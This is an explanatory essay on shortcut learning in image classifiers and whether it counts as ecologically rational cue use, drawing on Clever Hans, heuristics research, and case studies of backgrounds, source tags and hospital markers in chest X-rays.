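# Shortcut learning in neural networks as ecologically rational cue use: how to judge the claim

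## Shortcuts, cues and rules that fit their environment

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network solves its task by relying on a property of the data that its designers did not intend it to use. An image classifier may label a photograph "cow" because of the grass in it, and fail on a cow at the beach. Machine-learning researchers usually treat this as a defect. Some authors, drawing on the psychology of decision-making, have proposed a more favourable reading, in which the network has found a simple rule that fits the environment where it learned, and using the rule in that environment is rational. Psychologists call this kind of fit ecological rationality. Whether the favourable reading holds for a particular shortcut is largely an empirical question, but stating it properly requires some terms from both fields.

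### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German horse named Hans became famous for answering questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping with a forefoot. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported the tests that explained the horse's performance. Hans answered 90 to 100% of the questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer, but at most 10% when the questioner did not, and Pfungst attributed those few correct answers to chance.

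Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could certainly see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 (6%) in which he certainly could not. An earlier pair of blinders had been too small, so in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. He got 72% of those right. The horse's owner, Mr. von Osten, had counted such doubtful cases as tests without sight, which made Hans seem to need no visual signal.

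The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, a questioner would bend forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans would start tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped. Questioners did this without knowing it, and spectators who did not know what to look for never noticed. Once Pfungst had found the movement, he could get any answer from Hans. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

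The exhibitions were therefore worthless as a demonstration of arithmetic, but watching heads was an excellent way for Hans to get carrots. Nearly everyone who questioned him knew the answer, and with a practised questioner the jerk came at the right moment about nine times in ten. The method failed only when Pfungst brought in questioners who did not know the answer or hid the questioner from Hans. Both assessments are correct, and much of the dispute about neural networks arises because one side makes the first kind of assessment and the other makes the second.

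Psychologists would call the head jerk a cue, meaning any property of an input that carries information about the right answer. The numbers in the question were also cues, but only an animal able to add could have used them.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many network failures under the heading of shortcut learning and lists the Clever Hans effect among the older names for it. The paper also describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of the walls, although a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story comes from a colleague's recollection, which one of the paper's authors confirmed by email decades later, so it illustrates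 the idea without adding much evidence. Pfungst's counts are far better evidence that animals rely on unintended cues.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

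Every trained network implements some decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers. Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules into four nested sets, according to the tests that a rule passes:

1. The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. "Answer *star* if the picture contains a white pixel" is a rule, but moons have white pixels as well.
2. Within it are the rules that give the right answers on the training pictures. Some of these merely fit accidents of those particular pictures and fail on fresh ones from the same source, which is what statisticians mean by overfitting.
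3. A smaller set also works on fresh pictures from the training distribution, the population of examples from which the training data came. Researchers call a test of this sort i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". In the toy example at least three rules pass it: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the stars are bigger than the moons.
4. The smallest set contains the intended solution, which keeps working when the pictures change in position or size. Here that means going by shape. Shape is the core feature, the property that the designers intended the network to use.

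A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails when conditions differ from the training distribution in ways the designers care about. Researchers expose shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training distribution. Scores on i.i.d. data can't distinguish the position rule from the shape rule, because both rules give the same answers on those data.

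This definition depends on what somebody intended, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If a designer had wanted a detector of positions, the network in the toy example would have found the intended solution and shape would have been the distraction. They also grant that the training pictures gave no indication of which of the two the designers wanted. Defenders of shortcuts build on this concession, but what a network learns also depends on the architecture its designers choose. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the picture, could not have taken the position shortcut at all, even with the same training pictures.

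### Ecological rationality

The other half of the vocabulary begins with the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who in the 1940s used the term "ecological validity" for a measure of how informative a cue is about the world. The colour of a banana's skin has high ecological validity for ripeness, while a sticker on the skin has almost none. (Many psychologists now use the phrase to mean the realism of an experiment instead.) Brunswik thought that psychologists had to study the environment as closely as the organism, because a cue's usefulness depends on the relation between the two.

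Herbert Simon applied a similar idea to rationality. In classical theories of choice, a decision-maker lists all outcomes, attaches probabilities and values to them and picks the best option. Simon pointed out that real people lack the time and computing power to do this, and that they often don't need them, because environments have regularities that let simple methods work. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein quote his image of a pair of scissors, whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the decision-maker. They complain that psychologists had studied only the decision-maker's abilities. With Peter Todd and other colleagues, they went on to build a research programme on heuristics, simple rules designed to leave out part of the available information.

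Gigerenzer (2008) judges a strategy's ecological rationality by the class of problems on which it works, and he applies this test to logic and statistics as well as to rules of thumb. In their 2002 paper on recognition, Goldstein and Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational if it exploits structures of information in the environment. In a more recent review, *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) hold that cognitive processes are neither rational nor irrational in themselves and that their success depends on how well they fit the relevant environment. They also ask how much accuracy a decision-maker may lose by simplifying, a question that enthusiasts for the programme tend to neglect.

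Together, these statements amount to the view that a rule is rational to the degree that it serves its user's goals in a particular environment. Anyone who calls a rule ecologically rational therefore has to specify the goal and the reference environment, which is the set of situations against which the rule's success is judged. Given the goal of getting carrots, watching heads was rational for Hans with questioners who knew the answer, but it was a poor rule relative to all possible questioners.

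### How good a cue is, in numbers

Two numbers describe a cue. Cue validity is how often the cue points to the right answer in the cases where it gives a verdict. If R is the number of right verdicts and W the number of wrong ones,

validity = R / (R + W).

Coverage is the share of all cases in which the cue gives any verdict:

coverage = (R + W) / (all cases).

Researchers who study heuristics call this second number the discrimination rate. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated both numbers for the task of deciding which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Their environment was the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people, and they used nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether the city had a football team in the top league. That cue can be used to choose between two cities only if one has a team in the top league and the other does not.

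Five cities are enough to calculate a cue's coverage and validity by hand. In the data, Cologne, Stuttgart and Nuremberg had a team, while Essen and Düsseldorf did not. Five cities make ten pairs, and in six of them only one city had a team, so the cue's coverage is 0.6. The city with a team is the larger one in three of those six pairs: Cologne and Essen, Cologne and Düsseldorf, and (by some 4,000 inhabitants) Stuttgart and Düsseldorf. It is the smaller one in Stuttgart and Essen, Nuremberg and Essen, and Nuremberg and Düsseldorf. The cue's validity is therefore 0.5, no better than chance. Over all 83 cities, the same cue has a validity of 0.87 and a coverage of 0.30. The five cities are not a representative sample, but they show that a cue's validity depends on the set of cases in which it is measured.

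Coverage matters as much as validity. Someone who uses a single cue and guesses whenever it is silent can expect to be right in a share of cases equal to

coverage × validity + (1 − coverage) / 2.

Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00 in this environment, but it separates only the pairs that include Berlin, so its coverage is 0.02. A person who relied on it alone would be right about 51% of the time. Having a university has a validity of only 0.71, but it separates 51% of the pairs. Used alone, it gives about 61% correct answers, the same as the football cue.

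### Take-the-best

People usually have several cues. Take-the-best, the rule that Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed for this situation, checks cues in order of validity and decides on the first one that separates the options. (In its full form it begins with a check on recognition: a person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one.) For three large cities the five most valid cues look like this:

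| Cue | Validity | Coverage | Cologne | Düsseldorf | Stuttgart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 0.02 | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | 0.25 | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | 0.30 | yes | no | yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | 0.38 | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | 0.30 | no | yes | yes |

Suppose the rule must decide whether Cologne or Düsseldorf is larger. Neither is the national capital, so the first cue doesn't distinguish them. Both have hosted expositions, so the second cue doesn't either. Cologne has a football team in the top league and Düsseldorf does not, so the rule stops there and picks Cologne. This is correct, since Cologne had 953,551 inhabitants in these data and Düsseldorf had 575,794. Düsseldorf is a state capital and Cologne is not, but that cue comes later in the list, and no later cue can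 change the decision.

Take-the-best gets Cologne against Stuttgart wrong. The first four cues do not distinguish the two cities, and the fifth, state capital, favours Stuttgart. The rule therefore picks Stuttgart, although Cologne has over 370,000 more people. A rule that relies on a cue with a validity of 0.77 will make mistakes like this. Its defenders can accept that, because their claim is that the rule does about as well as more laborious methods, or better, over the whole set of pairs.

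### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested that defence in a computer simulation that compared take-the-best with five methods that use all the cues, including multiple regression, the standard statistical technique for weighting several predictors. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them. Later work extended the comparison to 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) report in *Homo Heuristicus* that regression fitted the original data better than take-the-best did but predicted new cases worse. Regression used 7.7 cues on average and take-the-best 2.4. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect, in which more information or computation lowers accuracy beyond some point, even when it takes no extra time or effort.

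The explanation is statistical. The expected error of a prediction method is the sum of three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across many training samples. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next, and noise is the error that no method can remove. A flexible method has little bias because it can fit almost any shape, but with few data it also fits the random variation in the sample, so its variance is high. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with temperature curves. They took a made-up location whose true yearly pattern was a cubic curve, drew samples of 30 noisy observations and fitted polynomials of different degrees. A quadratic curve is biased because it cannot reproduce a cubic one, yet it predicted better than a polynomial of degree ten, which could reproduce the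 true curve exactly but also fitted the noise. Take-the-best benefits in the same way. It ignores the dependencies between cues, so it avoids the errors of estimating them from a small sample.

The effect does not hold in every environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton also compared take-the-best with a more laborious version that recalculates the validity of each remaining cue when the earlier ones fail to decide. The simple version predicted better in one artificial environment and worse in another, even though it had no bias in the second. Nick Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that take-the-best was competitive with a small neural network and other complex methods when it could learn from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse than them when it had more. Brighton later showed that they had tested the methods partly on the cities used for training, which makes methods that overfit look better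 than they are. When the training and test cities were kept separate, take-the-best outperformed the other methods at every sample size.

The researchers learned the order of the cues on some of the cities and tested it on the rest of the same list, which limits what the results can show about shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues would call this an i.i.d. test, and shortcuts pass i.i.d. tests by definition. The studies show that a rule that ignores information can do very well on new cases from a familiar population, but they don't show how it does when the population changes.

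### The claim in favour of shortcuts

Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, apply ecological rationality directly to shortcut learning. They propose that engineers should build human cognitive biases into machine-learning systems, and describe the paper as a tentative first exploration. They use shortcut learning as a case study of a useful bias that networks have already acquired without engineers building it in.

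They observe that shortcuts have contributed to many of the successes of image classification, and suggest that a shortcut may be the artificial counterpart of a "one-clever-cue" heuristic, by which an animal bases a decision on a single helpful cue. Their example is the gaze heuristic. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball player uses it to catch a ball that is already high in the air. The player fixes their gaze on the ball and adjusts their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This takes them to where the ball comes down without their knowing its speed, its spin or the wind. Dogs chasing a Frisbee also keep a constant angle.

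One-clever-cue heuristics can be ecologically rational, depending on the environment, and Fabi and Hagendorff argue that shortcuts are ecologically rational in the environment where the network learned them. A network that reads a hospital's marker on an X-ray instead of the lungs does well on scans from that hospital, and one that relies on grass is well adapted to classifying cows on meadows. When such a network fails elsewhere, Fabi and Hagendorff write, "the error lies with the experimenters", who did not supply a sufficiently varied dataset.

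Fabi and Hagendorff support this with a comparison from Geirhos and colleagues, who liken shortcut learning to a student memorising the textbook for a multiple-choice exam. Geirhos and colleagues use the student as a warning, because he gets a good grade but understands little. Fabi and Hagendorff reply that if the student wanted a good grade, memorising served his goal, and nobody should blame him if the examiner had hoped for something else. They add that a more thorough understanding is still worth aiming for in machines.

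The claim is persuasive as a correction. The network in the stars-and-moons example did what its training rewarded, and it makes little sense to call its rule a mistake for pictures in which position reveals the answer. However, Fabi and Hagendorff offer no experiment of their own on shortcuts, and the analogy has at least two weaknesses.

The gaze heuristic uses a single cue, as many shortcuts do, but it works in any ballpark because the geometry of a falling ball is the same everywhere. By contrast, a hospital's marker predicts disease only because of how the scans were collected. A rule can use few cues without failing under new conditions, or fail while using many. The success of take-the-best or the gaze heuristic therefore supports using few cues, but it doesn't support shortcuts, which are defined by their failure under new conditions.

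The tension between the paper's case study and its general argument for cognitive biases is harder to resolve. The general argument is that biases help in unstable environments, where the future differs from the past, and that they can improve performance on data unlike the training data. But the case study is about shortcuts, which researchers recognise by their failure on such data. If shortcuts are ecologically rational, it is because they suit a stable environment, which is not the reason the rest of the paper gives.

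### What the two sides disagree about

Geirhos and colleagues take it as clear that "shortcut learning is to be avoided". They accept most of the facts Fabi and Hagendorff rely on, including that networks score highly on familiar data and cannot learn their designers' intentions from the training set. They differ in wanting a score to measure an underlying ability, such as recognising objects, and they consider a dataset useful only as long as it stands in for that ability. On this view, a network that does well on the dataset without having the ability has failed at what mattered.

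They are closer to Fabi and Hagendorff than the slogans suggest, since they too attribute shortcuts partly to biased data. But they doubt that more data will solve the problem, because even very large and varied datasets contain systematic biases. They also argue that networks settle on whatever solution is easiest to learn, which depends on the architecture, the training objective and the optimisation method as well as the data. This matters for the comparison with heuristics because take-the-best puts the most valid cue first. A learner that puts the easiest cue first will look the same when that cue is also the most valid, but much less rational when it isn't.

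So the claim has to be judged separately for each network and cue. This means answering six questions in order, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. What is the reference environment, and whose goal counts? Until someone has named both, the two sides can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts.
2. How good is the cue in that environment? This takes its validity and its coverage, measured on the cases that matter and not on a convenient sample of them.
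3. Does the network use the cue at all? A cue can be present and highly valid while the network goes by something else, and von Osten's small blinders show how easily a careless test gives the wrong answer.
4. Does the network rely on the cue more heavily than the best possible use of all the available cues would justify? A rule can beat chance comfortably and still waste better information that was there in the same data.
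5. What do people do with the same cues? The comparison with human heuristics assumes a likeness that experiments can check.
6. What happens when the environment changes or widens? The size of the loss matters here, and so does the possibility of changing the rule, since people can often switch to another one when the first stops working.

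## Naming the environment and the goal: backgrounds, source tags and hospital markers

The statement that a rule fits its environment is neither true nor false until somebody names the environment and the goal. For a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, at least four sets of scans could count as the environment:

- the training sample, meaning the particular scans on which engineers trained the network;
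- the training distribution, which also includes next month's scans from the same hospitals, gathered in the same way;
- the place of use, perhaps a single emergency department that buys the network;
- the wider world of all the chest X-rays that anyone might take.

An overfitted rule can match the training sample perfectly and be useless for the next patient, so the sample is too narrow to be of interest. Fabi and Hagendorff call shortcuts ecologically rational in the environment where the network learned them, and the most charitable reading is that they mean the training distribution. Most complaints about shortcuts concern the place where the network is used or the wider world.

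The goal is just as easy to leave vague. Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels in the training data. The designers want something else, such as a warning when a patient has pneumonia, and use the loss as a stand-in, so a rule can achieve a low loss and still fail at their purpose.

Backgrounds, source tags and hospital markers are the standard examples of cues that networks were not supposed to use. The correlation between cue and answer has a different source in each case, so the cues work in different environments.

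### Backgrounds

Cows stand on grass more often than on beaches, and photographs of cows reflect this. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three pictures of cows through a commercial recognition service. For cows on a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside picture, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For the other, its most specific animal label was "mammal".

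Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper's main experiment used many more, taken by camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A camera trap stays in one spot, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture, and no photographer chooses the shot. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 randomly chosen locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a convolutional network on pictures taken on even days at ten locations, then tested it on pictures from odd days at the same ten locations and on pictures from nine locations it had never seen. They alternated the days because a split at a single date would have added a change of season, with different vegetation and animals.

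The network misclassified 19.06% of pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so it probably does not explain the gap.

It is less clear how much of the gap is due to the background. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error fell by more than half in both cases, to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The error at new locations was still more than twice that at familiar ones. However, a crop keeps some background, and the locations also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the network depended on familiar places than that it depended on backgrounds specifically.

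The network could also have done better at familiar locations by recognising the location and favouring the animals common there, since each location had its own mix of species. This would be a sensible use of a real correlation, but it would not help at a camera the network had never seen. We cannot tell from the error rates alone whether the network did this.

For a biologist who will only use those ten cameras, the relevant error rate is 19%, or 8% with cropping. But Beery and colleagues describe a user who trains a network on a few pilot locations and then wants to run it on hundreds of others. That user needs the figures for new locations, though even these come from the same region with the same species. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model for recognising animals across regions and tests it on this dataset and on one from the African savanna.

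Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background more directly. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, then separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy apparently came from the size of the hole where the object had been, since a network trained only on cut-out objects still classified about 23% of pictures correctly when the object was removed.

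To measure how far ordinary networks rely on backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background taken from another picture. In one test the new background came from the same class as the object, and in the other from a class chosen at random. Both sets of pictures have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy reflects the background. The results for one standard architecture, ResNet-50, were as follows:

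| Test pictures | Trained on the nine classes only | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The two networks perform almost the same on the original photographs. The one trained on nine classes loses 14.3 points when the backgrounds become random, while the one trained on all of ImageNet loses 6.0. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training pictures explained the difference, and found that neither explained much of it.

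They also trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, so that the background carried no information about the class. On new pictures with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs, but it was less accurate on the original photographs. Backgrounds in ordinary photographs are correlated with the objects, so ignoring them lowers accuracy. Which network is better adapted therefore depends on the pictures it has to classify.

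The researchers also found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background could make the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This figure is more alarming but less informative about ordinary use, because they searched for the most misleading background and in few environments does anyone do that. The paper's conclusions about backgrounds are mixed. More accurate ImageNet models extracted more information from backgrounds and also coped better with misleading ones, and people use scene context too.

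### Source tags

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report a cue they found in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text in the corner stating where the picture came from. The tags were distinctive of horse pictures for reasons unrelated to horses, and nobody had noticed this for almost a decade.

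Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that both scored well on this set. One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older kind of system that summarises the statistics of many small patches of a picture. The other was a deep neural network trained on other pictures and then adapted to PASCAL.

They examined both with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score that a classifier gives to a class, such as "horse", and works backwards. At each step it divides the score among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. If R_p is the share of pixel p and f(x) is the score for picture x, the shares add up to the score:

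Σ R_p = f(x).

The shares, when coloured in, form a heatmap showing which parts of the picture supported the answer. On some horse pictures, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where the tag was.

A heatmap only suggests what a classifier uses, so the researchers also altered the pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the deep network's. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The most famous Clever Hans classifier was therefore not a deep network, and a deep network tested on the same pictures relied on the horse itself.

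The deep network had a different shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps by hand. They found it with a second method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy calculates a heatmap for every picture in a class and clusters the heatmaps that look alike, so a person has to inspect only a few groups. It sorted the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other surroundings of riding, and two on source tags, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

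For the deep network's aeroplane class, SpRAy found a group of heatmaps concentrated at the edges of the picture. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly.

The tag was a good cue on PASCAL's own test pictures because they came from the same collection. But the labels of those pictures are already known. The test is meant to show whether a classifier can find horses in other pictures, and Lapuschkin and colleagues expect a classifier that relies on the tag to do badly at that. The padding is an even more fragile cue. Aeroplanes do appear against blue sky, but the blue border depended on a step in the researchers' own software, so an engineer could change the network's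 environment by editing that step.

### Hospital markers

Hospital markers are harder to judge because their correlation with disease is partly real. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans but only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's scans came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.

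The study measures performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen scan with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

Most of the higher figure is available to somebody who never looks at a lung. Suppose a rule gives every Mount Sinai scan a high score and every NIH scan a low one. In the full data, about 91% of the scans with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it come from the NIH. If one draws a scan with pneumonia and a scan without it, then:

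- in about 73% of draws (0.91 × 0.80) the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly;
- in about 2% it is the other way round, and the rule ranks them wrongly;
- in the remaining 25% both come from the same system, and the rule can only toss a coin.

This gives an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.25 / 2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test scans.

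A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospital systems apart correctly identified 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. It made particular use of the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left and right, but it could identify the system without them. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per scan were each enough to identify the system with at least 95% certainty.

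Zech and colleagues then varied how well the hospital system predicted pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the systems. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new patients from the same set and on the Indiana scans.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC on Indiana |
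|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the hospital a scan came from gave no information about the disease, and the network did about as well on scans from Indiana as on scans from the training hospitals. The more the two rates differed, the better it did on scans from the training hospitals. The Indiana results have wide margins of error because only 39 of the scans there showed pneumonia.

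The results for each hospital system separately are evidence against the claim that the network was well adapted to the hospitals where it learned. On Mount Sinai scans alone, the jointly trained network scored 0.805 and a network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802. On NIH scans alone, the jointly trained network scored 0.733 and a network trained only at the NIH scored 0.750. The jointly trained network scored 0.931 only when the test mixed patients from both places, and a doctor at Mount Sinai does not have to rank her patients against those of the NIH. A marker that appears on every scan from a hospital cannot help to decide which of that hospital's patients are ill. So the claim that such a network does well in its own hospital *because* it reads the marker is wrong, at least if doing well means picking out the sick.

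The hospital is useful information if the goal is accurate probabilities across both systems. Pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's scans, so a patient from there should get a higher probability, other things being equal. This assumes that the labels mean the same thing in both places, which is doubtful because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's scans counted a case as positive when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

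Training and using a network at a single site doesn't entirely remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's scans were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a marker can carry some information about patients even within one hospital.

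The study also gives an example where the goal matters more than the hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, by inserting a tube into the chest. Many scans labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a tube, and a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. That rule might work in every hospital that treats the condition this way, so a test in a new hospital might not expose it. But an emergency department needs to find untreated patients, who have no tube. One could call this a change of environment, from treated to untreated patients, but nobody would think to divide patients this way without knowing what the network was for.

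COVID-19 detection is a more extreme case. In 2020 many groups built networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays, and Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and their supervisor Su-In Lee at the University of Washington checked whether such networks worked for the right reasons. According to the university's computer science department, the Allen School (2021), they trained several networks using the methods in the published papers. The networks did very well on new images from the same dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals.

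The likely cause was what the researchers call worst-case confounding, where all the positive cases come from one source and all the negative cases from another. The source is then a cue with validity and coverage of 1.00, so a network can succeed by learning to recognise which dataset an image came from. Janizek adds that the usual techniques for correcting such an association do not work when it is perfect. The researchers also trained networks on a second dataset, drawn from a single region and presumably less confounded, but these lost about as much accuracy on outside images.

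To find out what the networks used, the team swapped the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that performance depended on it. They also used other networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, which usually fooled the networks under test. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the data made a large difference, while changing a network's architecture made little. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. DeGrave thought the COVID-19 networks were rarely or never used clinically, so the harm was probably small.

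*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which presents software for checking X-ray collections before training, states that more data of the same kind does not necessarily help. It lists shortcut learning as a major reason why there were so few clinically usable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic.

Correcting a shortcut after training is still difficult. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods under conditions chosen to resemble computer-aided diagnosis, with few data and a very strong unwanted correlation. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than the others. The most consistent one adds training pictures altered just enough to flip the network's answer. The study also found that validation data, which engineers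 set aside during training to choose between versions of a network, often contain the same correlation and too few examples that go against it to show which version has stopped relying on it. SpRAy, the method that revealed the padding shortcut, struggled with complex features and with classes where such examples were very rare.

### Correlations from the world and from the collection

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Steinmann and colleagues sort these cases by distinguishing the distribution of things in the world from the distorted version in a dataset. A correlation is world-induced if it already exists in the world, as when waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. It is collection-induced ("sampling-induced" in their wording) if it exists only because of how people gathered the data. In their example, the photographer's signature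 appears on the pictures of waterbirds but not on those of landbirds.

Both kinds can lead to shortcuts, and, as with the stars and moons, the intended task decides whether a given correlation is spurious.

The distinction helps in judging whether a shortcut is ecologically rational, because a world-induced correlation exists outside the dataset. A network that uses grass to recognise cows has a rule that works wherever cows are on grass, which is a large part of the world. But there is no reason to expect the source tag to accompany horses outside that collection and others assembled from the same sources.

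Hospital markers predict disease partly because patient populations differ and partly because of how researchers build datasets. Inpatients at Mount Sinai really were sicker than outpatients in Indiana, regardless of any dataset. But researchers decided which hospitals to pool and in what proportions, and those decisions made the hospital such a strong cue. In the worst-case COVID-19 datasets, the collectors created nearly all of the correlation between hospital and diagnosis. DeGrave contrasts this with a network that detects that a patient is elderly and raises its estimate because the disease is more common in older people. He says that this shortcut "is not wrong per se", although a doctor would not expect an X-ray reading to depend on it.

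The distinction also assumes that there is one true distribution to compare the dataset with. This is a tolerable simplification for waterbirds. For chest X-rays, it is not obvious which countries, departments and years the true distribution should include, and for an epidemic disease the answer changes from month to month. Deciding what to include means choosing a reference environment.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, propose a test that requires less knowledge of where a correlation came from. They accept that context can reasonably make a classifier more confident, so they call a spurious feature harmful only when it is enough by itself to trigger the class, without the object in the picture. Their main example is the bird feeder, which was clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds. Networks labelled photographs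 of feeders without any bird as "hummingbird".

The researchers distinguish two ways this goes wrong. A network may assign a class to pictures that don't contain the object, as with the empty feeder. Or the feature may occur with two classes, and the network may favour the one where it was more common in training. For instance, fireboats and fountains both appear with jets of water, and the network labelled bees photographed on a feeder "hummingbird". Using a visualisation method, one person could review all of ImageNet in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, the list had 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

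The Ferrari with a source tag clearly fails this test. Backgrounds do better, at least for the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, which recognised the class from the background alone in only 17.8% of cases. For that model, the background usually supports a classification but isn't enough on its own.

However, the test detects only false alarms, not omissions. A service that fails to find a cow on the beach has not mistaken the beach for a cow, but it may have missed the cow because it relies on grass. The test's result also has to be weighed against where the system is used. If a bird-watcher's camera mistakes an empty feeder for a bird, it will make that error many times a day when pointed at a feeder, but never in a forest without feeders.

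### Whether a dataset is a habitat

Egon Brunswik, whose measure of a cue's informativeness underlies the idea of cue validity, complained that psychologists sampled people carefully but then tested them in one or two artificial situations. They varied one factor and held the others fixed, which separated cues that normally occur together. Brunswik wanted experimenters to sample situations just as carefully, from the surroundings in which those people lived, and he called this representative design. In a study of how people judge size, published in the 1940s, he had an experimenter accompany a student through her ordinary days and stop her at intervals to ask about whatever she was looking at.

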